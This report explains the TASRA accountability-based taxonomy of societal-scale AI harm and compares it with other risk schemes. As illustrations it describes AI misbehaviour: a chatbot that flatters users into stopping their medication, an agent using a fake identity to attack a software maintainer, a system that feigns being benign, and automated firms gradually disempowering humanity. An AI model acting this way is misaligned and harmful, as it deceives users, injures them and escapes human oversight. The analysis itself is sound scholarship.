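# Classifying Societal-Scale AI Harm by Who Is Accountable

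## What it means to sort AI harm by who is accountable

An accountability-based taxonomy of AI harm sorts cases by who made the technology, whether those people acted as one group, what they expected to happen, and whether they meant to hurt anyone. Most lists of AI dangers start from the technical cause instead. The fullest accountability-based taxonomy is *TASRA* ("taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks"), a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It uses a short series of yes-or-no questions to place any large harm from AI in one of six types.

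An invented case helps define the terms. A developer trains a chatbot. A second company, the deployer, licenses it and uses it in a subscription app for people who sleep badly or feel anxious. Four hundred thousand people sign up. The chatbot's training has made it tend to agree with users, so when they write that their medication does nothing for them, it often agrees. Over a year, several thousand users stop taking prescribed drugs, and some are hospitalized. A health regulator has authority over apps like this one but has never examined it.

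### When a harm counts as societal

Critch and Russell distinguish harm to an individual, such as one user ending up in hospital, from harm to an entire society, which they call societal-scale harm. They also count harms to individuals or groups as societal-scale if they are widespread enough. Several thousand relapses might therefore qualify. The chatbot might also cause societal-scale harm by damaging a system that everybody depends on, for instance if patients in general began to trust the app over their doctors.

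Critch and Russell don't say how widespread a harm must be to count as societal-scale, and the chatbot is close to wherever the threshold would fall. The missing threshold hardly matters for the worst cases they have in mind, which extend to human extinction. It matters much more to anyone applying the scheme to an ordinary product that went wrong in many homes at once.

For support, Critch and Russell cite a figure from the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), an initial draft of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The figure gives examples of harms from AI, listing harms to individuals separately from "societal harm" and from harms to a system, such as large-scale damage to the financial system or the global supply chain. Critch and Russell reprinted it and marked in colour the parts they count as societal-scale. They claim only that the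 distinction shows up there "somewhat", which seems fair, since NIST was writing for a different purpose. Its draft is meant to help an organisation manage its own exposure, so it treats risk as a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is, whereas Critch and Russell classify harms without assessing their likelihood.

The draft also contained little about catastrophic risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, pointed out in its comments that NIST had dropped a passage on them that appeared in an earlier concept paper. NIST's finished guidance, *Framing Risk* (2023), has a broader list of who or what AI can harm, from individuals, organisations and society to the environment and the planet. NIST is now revising that version.

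### Four things "responsible" can mean

If a newspaper reports that the developer "was responsible" for the hospital admissions, it could mean that the developer caused them, had a duty to prevent them, deserves blame for them, or owes somebody money. People often switch between these meanings, and the two sides in a dispute about AI harm can argue at length before anyone notices that they are using different ones.

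The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsible" in the 1960s with a story about a sea captain. Karin Boxer reprints it, with each sense labelled, in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety (a duty). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (a cause), though he always held the winter storms responsible (another cause). Doctors thought him responsible for his actions (he was sane). A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths.

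Hart's own headings, which Boxer (2014), in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, examines one by one, are role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. Moral blame and legal liability both fall under his liability heading. For AI harm it is worth keeping those two apart, because a company can owe damages without having done anything shameful, and the reverse. Capacity, meaning the ability to understand and control what one does, then becomes a condition of blame. In the chatbot case the four senses come out like this:

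- Causing the harm. The chatbot's replies caused it, and so did the developer's training method, the deployer's decision to sell the thing to anxious people, and the users' own choice to stop their medication. Storms can be causes too, so this sense carries no judgement. Deborah G. Johnson, in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, gives the example of a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign: her failure to stop caused the crash, and she may still be blameless.
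- Having a duty. Hart ties role-responsibility to a distinctive place or office with duties attached, usually complex ones that need attention over a long period. The deployer took on such a role when it began to sell a health app. The regulator has one as well, and may have failed in it without having written a line of code or sent a single message to a user.
- Being blameworthy. On Johnson's account this typically takes three things together: the person had the capacity to understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. A product manager at the deployer who read the complaints and buried them meets all three. An engineer who tuned the model on user ratings, with no sign that the ratings rewarded flattery, probably does not.
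- Being liable. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to undergo punishment for it. Whether the developer or the deployer is liable depends on the rule that the court applies.

Two such rules matter most here. The first is negligence, under which a party is liable if it failed to take the care that a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable harm. A court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen that an agreeable chatbot would agree with users about medication, and what testing a careful developer would have done. Some philosophers doubt that carelessness should count against someone who never chose to do harm, above all in criminal law. Hart's answer, as Greenberg describes it in *What Does It Say About Me*, is that the careless person had the capacity to do what the law required. This reasoning applies fairly well to a company that has a testing team.

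Under strict liability, a party is liable whether or not it was careless. Johnson's example is a company that did everything possible to make a product safe and must still pay for the harm from a defect. She also describes the liable party as having no causal connection to the event. This is looser than the usual law on defective products, under which an injured customer normally has to show that the defect caused the injury. Several of Critch and Russell's questions concern what the creators foresaw. That matters a great deal under negligence, which depends on whether they took enough care, and much less under strict liability.

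### Accountability needs someone to answer to

Accountability differs somewhat from each of the four senses. The standard definition comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

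Each part excludes something that often passes for accountability. If the deployer publishes a long blog post about the hospital admissions, Bovens counts that as transparency, not accountability, because no particular forum is examining the company. The deployer is also not accountable to a regulator that can order it to explain itself but can do nothing about a bad answer. Consequences must be possible, even if none follows. Bovens deliberately says "consequences" rather than "sanctions", because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in getting redress.

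A forum can be a court, a regulator or auditor, a parliament, a body of professional peers, or the public and its interest groups. Forums judge by different standards, so the same conduct might satisfy one and not another. A court would hold the deployer to detailed legal standards, while a panel of engineers would care more about whether the testing was sound.

Accountability is also separate from liability here. The developer's chief executive may have to explain the chatbot to a parliamentary committee and be embarrassed on television, yet pay nothing. Under strict liability, the developer may pay in full without ever having to justify its conduct, because its conduct is not at issue. In an article on role responsibility, the legal scholar Peter Cane similarly divides Hart's liability-responsibility into attribution, accountability and liability.

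Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the difficulty he calls the problem of many hands also applies to software. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Courts and regulators often get around this by treating the organisation as a single actor and leaving it to deal with its own staff. That works for the developer and the deployer individually, but it doesn't help divide the blame between them.

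A harder problem arises when the forum can find no actor at all. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies Bovens's definition to AI and argues that in some arrangements no amount of effort can make accountability possible unless the arrangement itself changes. A rule that every AI agent must have a registered operator would be one such change. The AI system cannot be held accountable in a person's place, since nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse. The paper's test case is OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One such agent publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer after he turned down its code. It was using a made-up human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the only known actor was the agent, which could not answer for what it had done. Nguyen and colleagues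 found 17 of their 20 conditions of "unaccountability" in OpenClaw, though this is a single case, picked because it illustrates the framework.

Critch and Russell use "accountability" more loosely than Bovens does. They say their taxonomy is based on accountability, by which they mean whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. A forum would want to establish such facts before passing judgement, but the taxonomy does not include a forum.

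### Why Critch and Russell wrote the paper

People usually sort AI risk by mechanism, or how the harm comes about. In a well-known 2019 version, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe divided it into accidents, misuse and structure. Misuse means that a person uses a system to do harm, as when a fraudster sets up a chatbot to talk patients out of their treatment and into buying his supplements. An accident means that a system does something its makers did not want. This category usually includes misalignment, where a system pursues a goal other than the one people meant to give it. Structural risk comes from the situation around the technology. If wellness apps compete for attention and the flattering ones win, users suffer even though no one is misusing anything and every chatbot works as designed.

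By 2023, according to Critch and Russell, most research papers on societal-scale and existential risk had concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced AI system. They give no count to support this, but they cite an essay by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, on how rogue AIs may arise, as a clear statement of the argument about misalignment. They accept that misalignment remains a problem, but argue that it is not the only source of societal-scale harm, or even of extinction. Misinformation, election interference and racial injustice all weaken a society's ability to function and survive, and all of them can come from several systems interacting, or from people misusing a system that does what it was told. This partly corrects Russell's 2019 book, which modelled humanity and its machines as one human facing one machine, a view he and Critch call "not enough".

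In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Soon afterwards Bengio and Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, together called for a better articulation of the concrete risks, including extinction. In a forum post that June, also titled *TASRA*, Critch (2023) presented the paper as partly a response to such calls. The paper includes short fictional stories for four of its six types because people had been asking how, concretely, AI could cause such harm.

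### What the sorting is good for

Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only insofar as it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Covering every possible harm is not enough, they note, because sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover them all too.

Critch and Russell say their classification brings out new risks, including deliberate misuse and harms from the unanticipated interaction of many systems. If five rival wellness apps were each slightly too agreeable, an investigator looking for a misaligned system would test each chatbot separately and find little wrong with any of them. An investigator who first asked whether a single group was accountable would see that none was, and would then examine the market. Calling these risks "new" may be too strong, though, since Critch told readers of a forum who follow AI safety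 closely that many of the ideas would be familiar. The more modest claim that the classification keeps people from forgetting risks they already partly know about seems safe.

The case for using this classification to choose an intervention is stronger, because the same chatbot can cause the same injury to the same patients and call for quite different remedies depending on what the developer knew. If the developer built the chatbot as a small research prototype and never imagined four hundred thousand users, the remedies that Critch and Russell discuss include professional standards for predicting impact and systems designed to behave more cautiously as the number of running copies grows. If the developer knew about the medication problem and kept quiet because agreeable chatbots retain subscribers, better forecasting would not help. For that kind of indifference, Critch and Russell want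 outside audits and AI systems that auditors can understand.

Deciding who should answer for a harm is the most practical use of this classification and the least settled. NIST observes that organisations developing an AI system often lack information about how others will use it, and that a deployer may not recognise that its particular use carries risks the developer did not anticipate. NIST concludes that everyone involved shares responsibility, which is probably true but gives a regulator no basis for deciding whom to summon first. Critch and Russell's questions about expectation and intent reduce the number of candidates, but they concern the technology's creators, and in the chatbot case the complaints about medication went to the deployer.

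## The decision tree and the schemes that compete with it

Critch and Russell arrange their questions about creators as a decision tree. An analyst starts with a societal-scale harm brought about by AI technology and answers up to five yes-or-no questions. A "no" ends the process and gives the harm its type, while a "yes" leads to the next question. At the last question, either answer ends the process.

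1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is identifiable as primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffused responsibility.
2. Do the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, bigger than expected.
3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, worse than expected.
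4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference. They saw the harm coming and allowed it as a side effect of some other goal, such as profit or influence.
5. Are they primarily acting on behalf of a government? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

A single company developed the invented chatbot that agreed with users about their medication, so the first answer is yes, at least if one leaves the deployer aside. The company hoped to reach many people, so the second answer is also yes. It did not know about the medication problem, so the third answer is no and the harm is Type 3. If an internal memo then showed that the company had known, the third answer would change to yes. Nobody there wanted users to end up in hospital, so the harm would become Type 4. The analyst can answer these questions from interviews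 and company records without knowing much about how the chatbot works.

The questions don't specify a time, though. A developer that expected no trouble at launch but had read a hundred complaints by spring would answer differently at each point, and Critch and Russell don't say which answer counts. The natural fix is to classify the conduct by period, as Type 3 until the complaints arrived and Type 4 from then on.

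### A method from safety engineering

Critch and Russell modeled their decision tree on fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way a system can fail. The earliest work they cite is a 1961 Bell Labs study of launch control safety for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile.

In a conventional fault tree, the engineer writes the event to be avoided at the top, such as a launch that nobody ordered, and lists what could directly cause it. She then does the same for each cause until she reaches faults too basic to break down further, such as a stuck relay. Two main kinds of gate connect the levels. Under an "and" gate, the event above happens only if everything below it happens, while under an "or" gate any one of the causes is enough. She can then calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities of the basic faults. Suppose two switches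 fail independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year. If the launch needs both to fail, the chance is 1 in a million. If either is enough, it is about 1 in 500.

Critch and Russell describe the method more simply, as a tree whose root is the condition to be avoided and whose branches each test some condition. The tests usually check whether a subsystem is working, but they can also concern the ambient temperature or whether the system is undergoing testing. As long as the branches from every node are logically exhaustive, the leaves cover all possible circumstances. Critch and Russell keep this guarantee of coverage but do not use the gates.

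A conventional fault tree can use an AND gate to show that patients came to harm because the developer trained the chatbot to be agreeable *and* the deployer ignored the complaints. Critch and Russell's tree has no gates and places each case in a single category. If a harm took separate failures by two companies, the analyst has to treat one company as "the creators" or attribute the whole harm to diffused responsibility.

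### Why every case gets a type

The guarantee of coverage is easy to check. Write Q1 to Q5 for a "yes" to each question, and the six types are:

- Type 1: not Q1
- Type 2: Q1, not Q2
- Type 3: Q1 and Q2, not Q3
- Type 4: Q1, Q2 and Q3, not Q4
- Type 5: Q1, Q2, Q3 and Q4, not Q5
- Type 6: all five

The first question sorts every case into yes or no. Cases answered no exit the tree, and the rest go on to the second question, which sorts them in the same way. Any such chain of *n* questions has *n* + 1 exits, and each case leaves through exactly one of them.

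The tree's early exits cover many more combinations of answers than its late ones. Five yes-or-no answers can combine in 32 ways. Sixteen of these begin with a no and belong to Type 1. Eight belong to Type 2, four to Type 3, two to Type 4, and one each to Types 5 and 6. Some combinations make little sense, such as creators who expect no major impact on society but do expect a substantial risk to it. The count also doesn't measure how often each type occurs. Because Type 2 is an early exit, a Type 2 label is compatible with any answer about intent.

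The proof also assumes that each question has a true yes-or-no answer. The later questions are all about what "the creators" expect or intend. If several firms built the systems involved, each with its own objectives, they may have no shared expectation or intention, and "no" would be as misleading as "yes". Type 1 also removes these cases before the later questions apply, and Critch and Russell accordingly describe it as a hedge against Types 2 to 6 not being exhaustive.

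I think the hedge leaks a little.

A company can be unified enough to get a yes on the first question even if its safety team expects a disaster and its sales team doesn't. The second and third questions then have no single answer. An analyst can go by what the board believed, or she can change the first answer to no. If she often changes the answer, Type 1 becomes a category for any case that is hard to classify. Critch and Russell also don't define "major", "substantial" or "primarily", so two careful analysts can follow the same steps and reach different types.

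Full coverage is also easy to achieve. Even Critch and Russell's prime-number sorting covers every case with two leaves that never overlap. A question belongs in the tree only if its answer changes where people look for danger or what they do about it.

The fifth question probably does worst on this test. Critch and Russell say that the techniques for keeping AI weapons from criminals could also work against states without strong AI research labs. If so, the distinction that matters for prevention is between actors who can build advanced systems and actors who can't, which groups a poorly equipped government with a gang. Whether the culprits work for a state still matters a great deal for deciding who could put them on trial.

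### The Morris worm and the order of the questions

Changing the order of the questions would not affect coverage, but it can change a case's type. A computer worm from 1988 is a useful test. On 2 November that year, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet from a computer at MIT. According to *United States v. Morris*, the 1991 federal appeals court decision that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was, and he designed the worm to spread widely without using enough computing time to interfere with normal work.

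Morris's mistake was in how the worm copied itself. On reaching a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would set their machines to report a copy falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late.

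The worm was not AI, but Critch and Russell say that their tree can classify harms from "algorithms more broadly". They don't discuss the worm, so the classification here is this report's analysis. One person wrote and released it, so the answer to the first question is yes. He apparently did not expect a major impact on society, since he had tried to make the worm almost unnoticeable. The case is therefore Type 2, bigger than expected, which is settled at the second question, before the question of his intent arises.

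In court, the parties argued about intent. Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage, but the court held that the only intent the statute required was to get into the computers without authorisation. If the tree began with intent, an analyst would first face much the same argument, because breaking into other people's machines may or may not count as harming them.

The order of the questions can change how a harm is classified. Suppose Morris had written the worm to wipe one rival's files, and it had escaped and done what the real one did. He would have intended to harm somebody but expected no major impact on society. Critch and Russell's tree puts the question about impact before the one about intent, so this case is Type 2, along with accidental lab leaks. If intent came first, and every "yes" led straight to the question about governments, it would be Type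 5. Each classification has some merit, since Type 2 draws attention to his failure to contain the program and Type 5 to the fact that he wrote a malicious one. A Type 2 classification does not imply that the creator was innocent.

Even for the real worm, Type 2 is open to dispute. Morris expected his program to reach computers across the country. If reach alone counts as major impact, the answer to the second question becomes yes. The answer to the third is then no, because he foresaw no substantial risk, and the worm is Type 3. The more natural reading is that a program nobody notices has little impact, however many machines it reaches.

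### Yampolskiy's grid

The tree is partly a response to an older scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), he tried to explain how an AI system becomes hazardous. His grid has two rows for when this happens and four columns for why. The first three columns cover external causes, and the last covers changes that originate in the system itself. The table below gives some of his examples.

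| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Military robots; sabotage by a programmer, a tester or even a janitor | Bugs; goals that conflict with human values | An AI that arrives complete from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A system that improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker who flips one sign, so that a system for curing cancer maximizes cancer cases | A system that mishears a spoken command | A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware | A system that pretends to be benign for years |

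Yampolskiy considered the first column the most dangerous case and the hardest to defend against, because someone who designs an AI to be malevolent can also build in every other kind of unsafe component. He acknowledged that most of the problems he lists could go in several cells, and he put each where it seemed most likely to occur. The Morris worm would go in at least two, since Morris wrote intrusive software on purpose but made a mistake in the one-in-seven rule.

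Critch and Russell call the grid useful but non-exhaustive, because it assumes that the creators of a system share a single intention. When several systems are involved and their makers had different objectives, there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" to assign to a column.

This is mostly fair, but Critch and Russell's summary of the grid mentions only the first three causes and leaves out "independently". Under that heading, Yampolskiy notes that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe. He gives this one sentence, in a passage about superhuman systems that improve themselves, so ordinary trading programs from rival firms don't fit well there. An analyst could put those programs under "environment" instead, since each is part of the others' surroundings and Yampolskiy uses that column for miscellaneous cases. The grid would then cover them, but she still couldn't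 tell from the cell who should answer for the result.

The objection also fits the top row better than the bottom one. A hacker's purpose differs from the creators', and the grid has a cell for hackers, but the tree has no separate category for them. If a thief steals a program for piloting delivery drones and uses it to carry explosives, the analyst has to decide who "the creators" are. If they are the original programmers, the case looks like an unexpected repurposing, which is Type 2, but if the thief counts as a creator because he modified the program, it is Type 5.

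Yampolskiy's grid is the better tool for a team in charge of one system. Its columns cover hackers, bugs and faulty hardware, and its rows separate problems the team might catch by testing before release from those it can catch only by monitoring afterwards. The grid is much less useful when several owners are involved or when the question is who has to explain what happened.

### The MIT coding by entity, intent and timing

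Yampolskiy's grid was also the starting point for a much larger project, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, including *TASRA*. The researchers tried sorting a sample of the risks into the grid, revised the grid where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They found "cause" too broad to code and replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that this confused agents with tools (people use guns to kill, but a gun is not an actor), so they changed "actor" to "entity". They also made intent a separate question.

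Each risk in the final scheme gets three codes. The latest shares are as follows:

| Code | Main answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38% | 20% |
| Intent: whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

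"Other" covers anything mixed or unclear, so it works as a hedge in roughly the way Type 1 does. Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks on this scheme. In places they give 37% for humans and 21% for "other" entities, a difference too small to matter. The most common combination is intentional human action after deployment (18% of the risks), followed by unintentional AI action after deployment (14%).

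These shares describe the risks that framework writers discuss, not how often harm occurs. The coders recorded each risk as its source presented it and had no data on likelihood or severity. When the repository launched in 2024, the AI share was 51% against 34% for humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The team has since added more frameworks, including nine with about 200 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and the gap has narrowed to four percentage points. The likeliest reason is that the newer frameworks describe risks differently, so the narrower gap is not evidence that AI systems are behaving better. A single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

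The intent code works quite differently from Critch and Russell's fourth question, although the two look similar. "Intentional" here means that the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that foresees harm and carries on for profit therefore gets the same code as a terrorist, whereas the fourth question is meant to separate them. Harms that are bigger than expected and harms that are worse than expected both become "unintentional". The intention can also be the machine's. Among risks of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, coders attributed 74% to AI systems and marked 52% as intentional. If a court cannot summon an AI system, the code would be little help in deciding whom to call.

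The entity code has a similar weakness. Choosing poor training data counts as a human cause and generating harmful content counts as an AI cause, though poor training data often leads to harmful content. For the medication chatbot, the code would depend on whether the person describing the risk began with the training method or the replies. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. The split is too unreliable for that use, and they acknowledge elsewhere that many risks come from interactions between people and systems.

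Their coding of *TASRA* loses some of its detail about accountability. They recorded risks from humans and from AI systems but none under "other", where one would expect diffused responsibility to go. The repository also sorts risks by subject, into 24 subdomains, and *TASRA* appears in four. The passage on competitive dynamics quotes its description of willful indifference, and the one on lack of capability or robustness mentions its lab leaks and addictive products. *TASRA* is not listed under multi-agent risks, although harm from many interacting systems is one of the two things Critch and Russell say their taxonomy brings out. The omission may be due to timing, since early drafts of the scheme lacked that subdomain.

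The repository is the best of these schemes for finding risks missing from a list. An auditor can compare a company's risk register with the 24 subdomains, and a researcher can see that only 7% of frameworks cover multi-agent risks. Either would still need questions like Critch and Russell's to establish who should be held accountable for a particular event.

### Bostrom's types of vulnerability

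In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted technologies that might devastate civilization if somebody invented them, whether or not they involve AI. He sets the bar very high. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He also assumes a world roughly like the present one, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary enough that a few would welcome destruction. Bostrom numbers his types too, but his names for them are easier to keep apart from Critch and Russell's:

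- "Easy nukes" are technologies so destructive and so easy to use that a few people who want to cause devastation could do it.
- With a "safe first strike", powerful actors such as states are able to cause devastation and have an incentive to do so.
- In "worse global warming", a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the total is devastating.
- "Surprising strangelets" are technologies with a hidden danger, so that people cause the devastation by accident. The name refers to a hypothetical kind of matter that some people feared a particle collider might create.

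Bostrom's categories roughly match the tree's. Easy nukes resemble criminal weaponization, a safe first strike resembles state weaponization, and surprising strangelets resemble harm that is bigger or worse than expected. Willful indifference by a single company has no clear counterpart. The larger difference is that Bostrom sorts by who could cause devastation and what would motivate them, so he can classify a technology that has no creators yet. The tree requires a harm that has already happened, or one imagined in enough detail to say who built what.

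This makes Bostrom's types better for deciding in advance what institutions a technology would require. Easy nukes mainly require policing good enough to stop almost any individual, while safe first strikes and worse global warming require governance strong enough to bind states. The types are of little use for nearly everything below his threshold, including the chatbot and the Morris worm, and they never establish who was to blame.

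When many actors cause a harm, though, Bostrom's scheme offers something the tree lacks. An analyst who reaches Type 1 in the tree has established that no single group is primarily accountable. To classify the harm as "worse global warming", she would also have to identify the incentive that keeps each actor contributing to it, which a regulator would have to change.

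## Is one group accountable? Harm with diffused responsibility

The tree's first question is whether a unified group is "identifiable as primarily accountable" for creating the AI technology. Critch and Russell don't define such a group, but they give three examples: a company, a military and a social movement. A company's directors can make decisions that bind all its employees, whereas members of a social movement usually agree about something but have nobody who can give them orders. If agreement is enough to make a group unified, a loosely organized open-source project might count too.

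A stricter reading of "unified" suits the purpose better. Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires an actor that can explain its conduct and face consequences, so one could call a group unified if somebody can answer for all of it and change what it does. By this test, the developer of the medication chatbot is unified, five rival wellness apps are not, and a social movement is unified only if its members follow its leaders.

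The group must also be identifiable. If someone writes a harmful program alone and hides so well that no investigator can find her, the answer is no until she is caught.

The question also leaves unclear what the group must be accountable for. It mentions only creating the technology, but Critch and Russell's summary of Type 1 covers "creation or use". In their story "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about people from public information. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant will be arrested in the next year. People who resemble past convicts can't find work, some of them steal to get by, and the police, who use the same algorithm, look harder at the unemployed. Each arrest then makes the next prediction worse. The scientists seem to be a unified group of creators, so the question, read literally, would exclude the case from Type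 1. Critch and Russell put it there anyway, presumably because the harm came from employers and police who never coordinated. To follow their practice, an analyst has to ask the question about use as well as creation.

### The Production Web

Critch and Russell claim that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way. They point out that some systems of production already run without people. An algal bloom takes energy from the sun and materials from the sea, and sometimes gives off toxins that poison swimmers. A few fully automated industries might also supply one another in a closed loop, with side effects for everyone outside it. Their story about this, "The Production Web", goes through four stages:

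1. AI spreads while it is still doing its users good. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival companies turn it into assistants for managers. The assistants turn out to be able to run a manager's staff directly. One company adds an assistant for engineers, which can upgrade the one for managers. Goods get cheaper, and most people who lose their jobs leave with generous severance pay.
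2. People gradually hand over control because competition rewards speed. Automated companies decide faster, and they prefer to trade with each other because deals close faster that way. Companies that insist on human workers can't match their prices, and nearly all of them automate or fail. Firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and robotic manufacturing end up supplying each other with everything they need.
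3. People can't agree on when to slow down or stop. Auditors find no paper trail that a human can read, and board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just appeasing them. The harm grows so slowly that there is never an obvious moment to act.
4. The companies no longer need human customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect them. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people shut the web down and live through decades of hardship and possibly famine. At worst, they end up at war with the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

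Nobody in the story wants this outcome. The companies pursue profit, size, market share and status, a mix of goals their software learned by imitating human business leaders. They are hard to shut down because people have come to depend on them. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to spend their lives defending the trees.

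### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) told this story before the taxonomy existed, in several versions that change who does what but all end in human extinction. Managers automate first in one version and engineers in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand regular reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind.

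Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the person in front may change several times. Stopping one walker from getting to the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else.

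In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going even if one company slows down, because that company loses business to others that don't. Shutting down or fining any one company would leave an opening for another. Critch gives two explanations for the resulting extinction and regards them as compatible. One is that many agents contributed and none was primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. Giving every AI system a strong preference for human survival might address the first problem, and reducing competitive pressure might address the second.

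This gives a rough test for the tree's first question. If the harm would still have happened no matter which one actor was removed, no single actor is primarily accountable. The test isn't enough to settle accountability, though, because under it neither of two people who independently put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup would be primarily accountable.

Critch's versions all assume that firms that automate will quickly drive out those that don't. One reviewer who otherwise admired the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers might revolt. This objection matters most at the second stage, where the story depends on nearly every company giving in to competitive pressure.

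### Would competition be enough?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in an exchange with Critch that year. He accepted that competition would lead firms to automate and produce a great deal, but he didn't see why the proceeds would stop reaching the owners. If each company's AI served the company's shareholders, he argued, it would still pay them when they asked, and it would work hard to get them drinking water if supplies ran short. An AI that let its owners die of thirst would be misaligned in the usual sense, and the remedy would be the usual alignment research.

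Christiano also thought that competition works too slowly to remove human values. Suppose people reinvest 99% of their income on average, but one woman reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In the simplest model, where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, her wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so she keeps 69% of her original share. Wars and taxes would shift far more wealth than this difference in saving.

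Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, a board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards can't reach an agreement. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment.

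Critch then described a faction within one country that values efficiency above everything else. It makes the country more productive, a rival copies it, and each step is too small to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked why such a faction would outcompete people who also invest but care about human life. He doubted that American and Chinese manufacturers, for example, would cooperate better than their governments do, since a firm that gave away its know-how would lose money. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that a handful of great powers could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders in time. The two sides did not reach agreement, and Critch still put the chance of extinction this century through a race of this kind at 10% or more.

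Christiano has the better argument about slow economic drift, because Critch never gave a convincing example of how the ruthless faction would win. Critch's point about the boards is stronger, since it requires only that managers accept small risks under pressure. Either way, no unified group is behind the harm, so it is Type 1, but an investigation would go differently. If Christiano is right, a regulator can ask each company's developer why the product failed its owner. If Critch is right, many of the developers will truthfully reply that they delivered what the client ordered.

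*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a mechanism that Critch's replies lacked. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after humans, even if no AI system seizes power. The effects also spread between these areas. For example, wealth from automated firms can buy political influence, and the resulting laws can speed up automation.

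This bears on Christiano's objection, because shareholders can collect dividends only as long as a state enforces their claims. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms, and needs neither its citizens' labour nor their consent, might enforce those claims less reliably. But the argument is theoretical and gives no rate at which this would happen. Pensioners are probably the best evidence that people can stay protected after they stop being economically useful, as long as their votes still count. They do little paid work but can vote, and many democracies look after them fairly well.

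### The flash crash

Critch and Russell give one real example of Type 1, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In their account, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before humans stepped in and reversed the damage.

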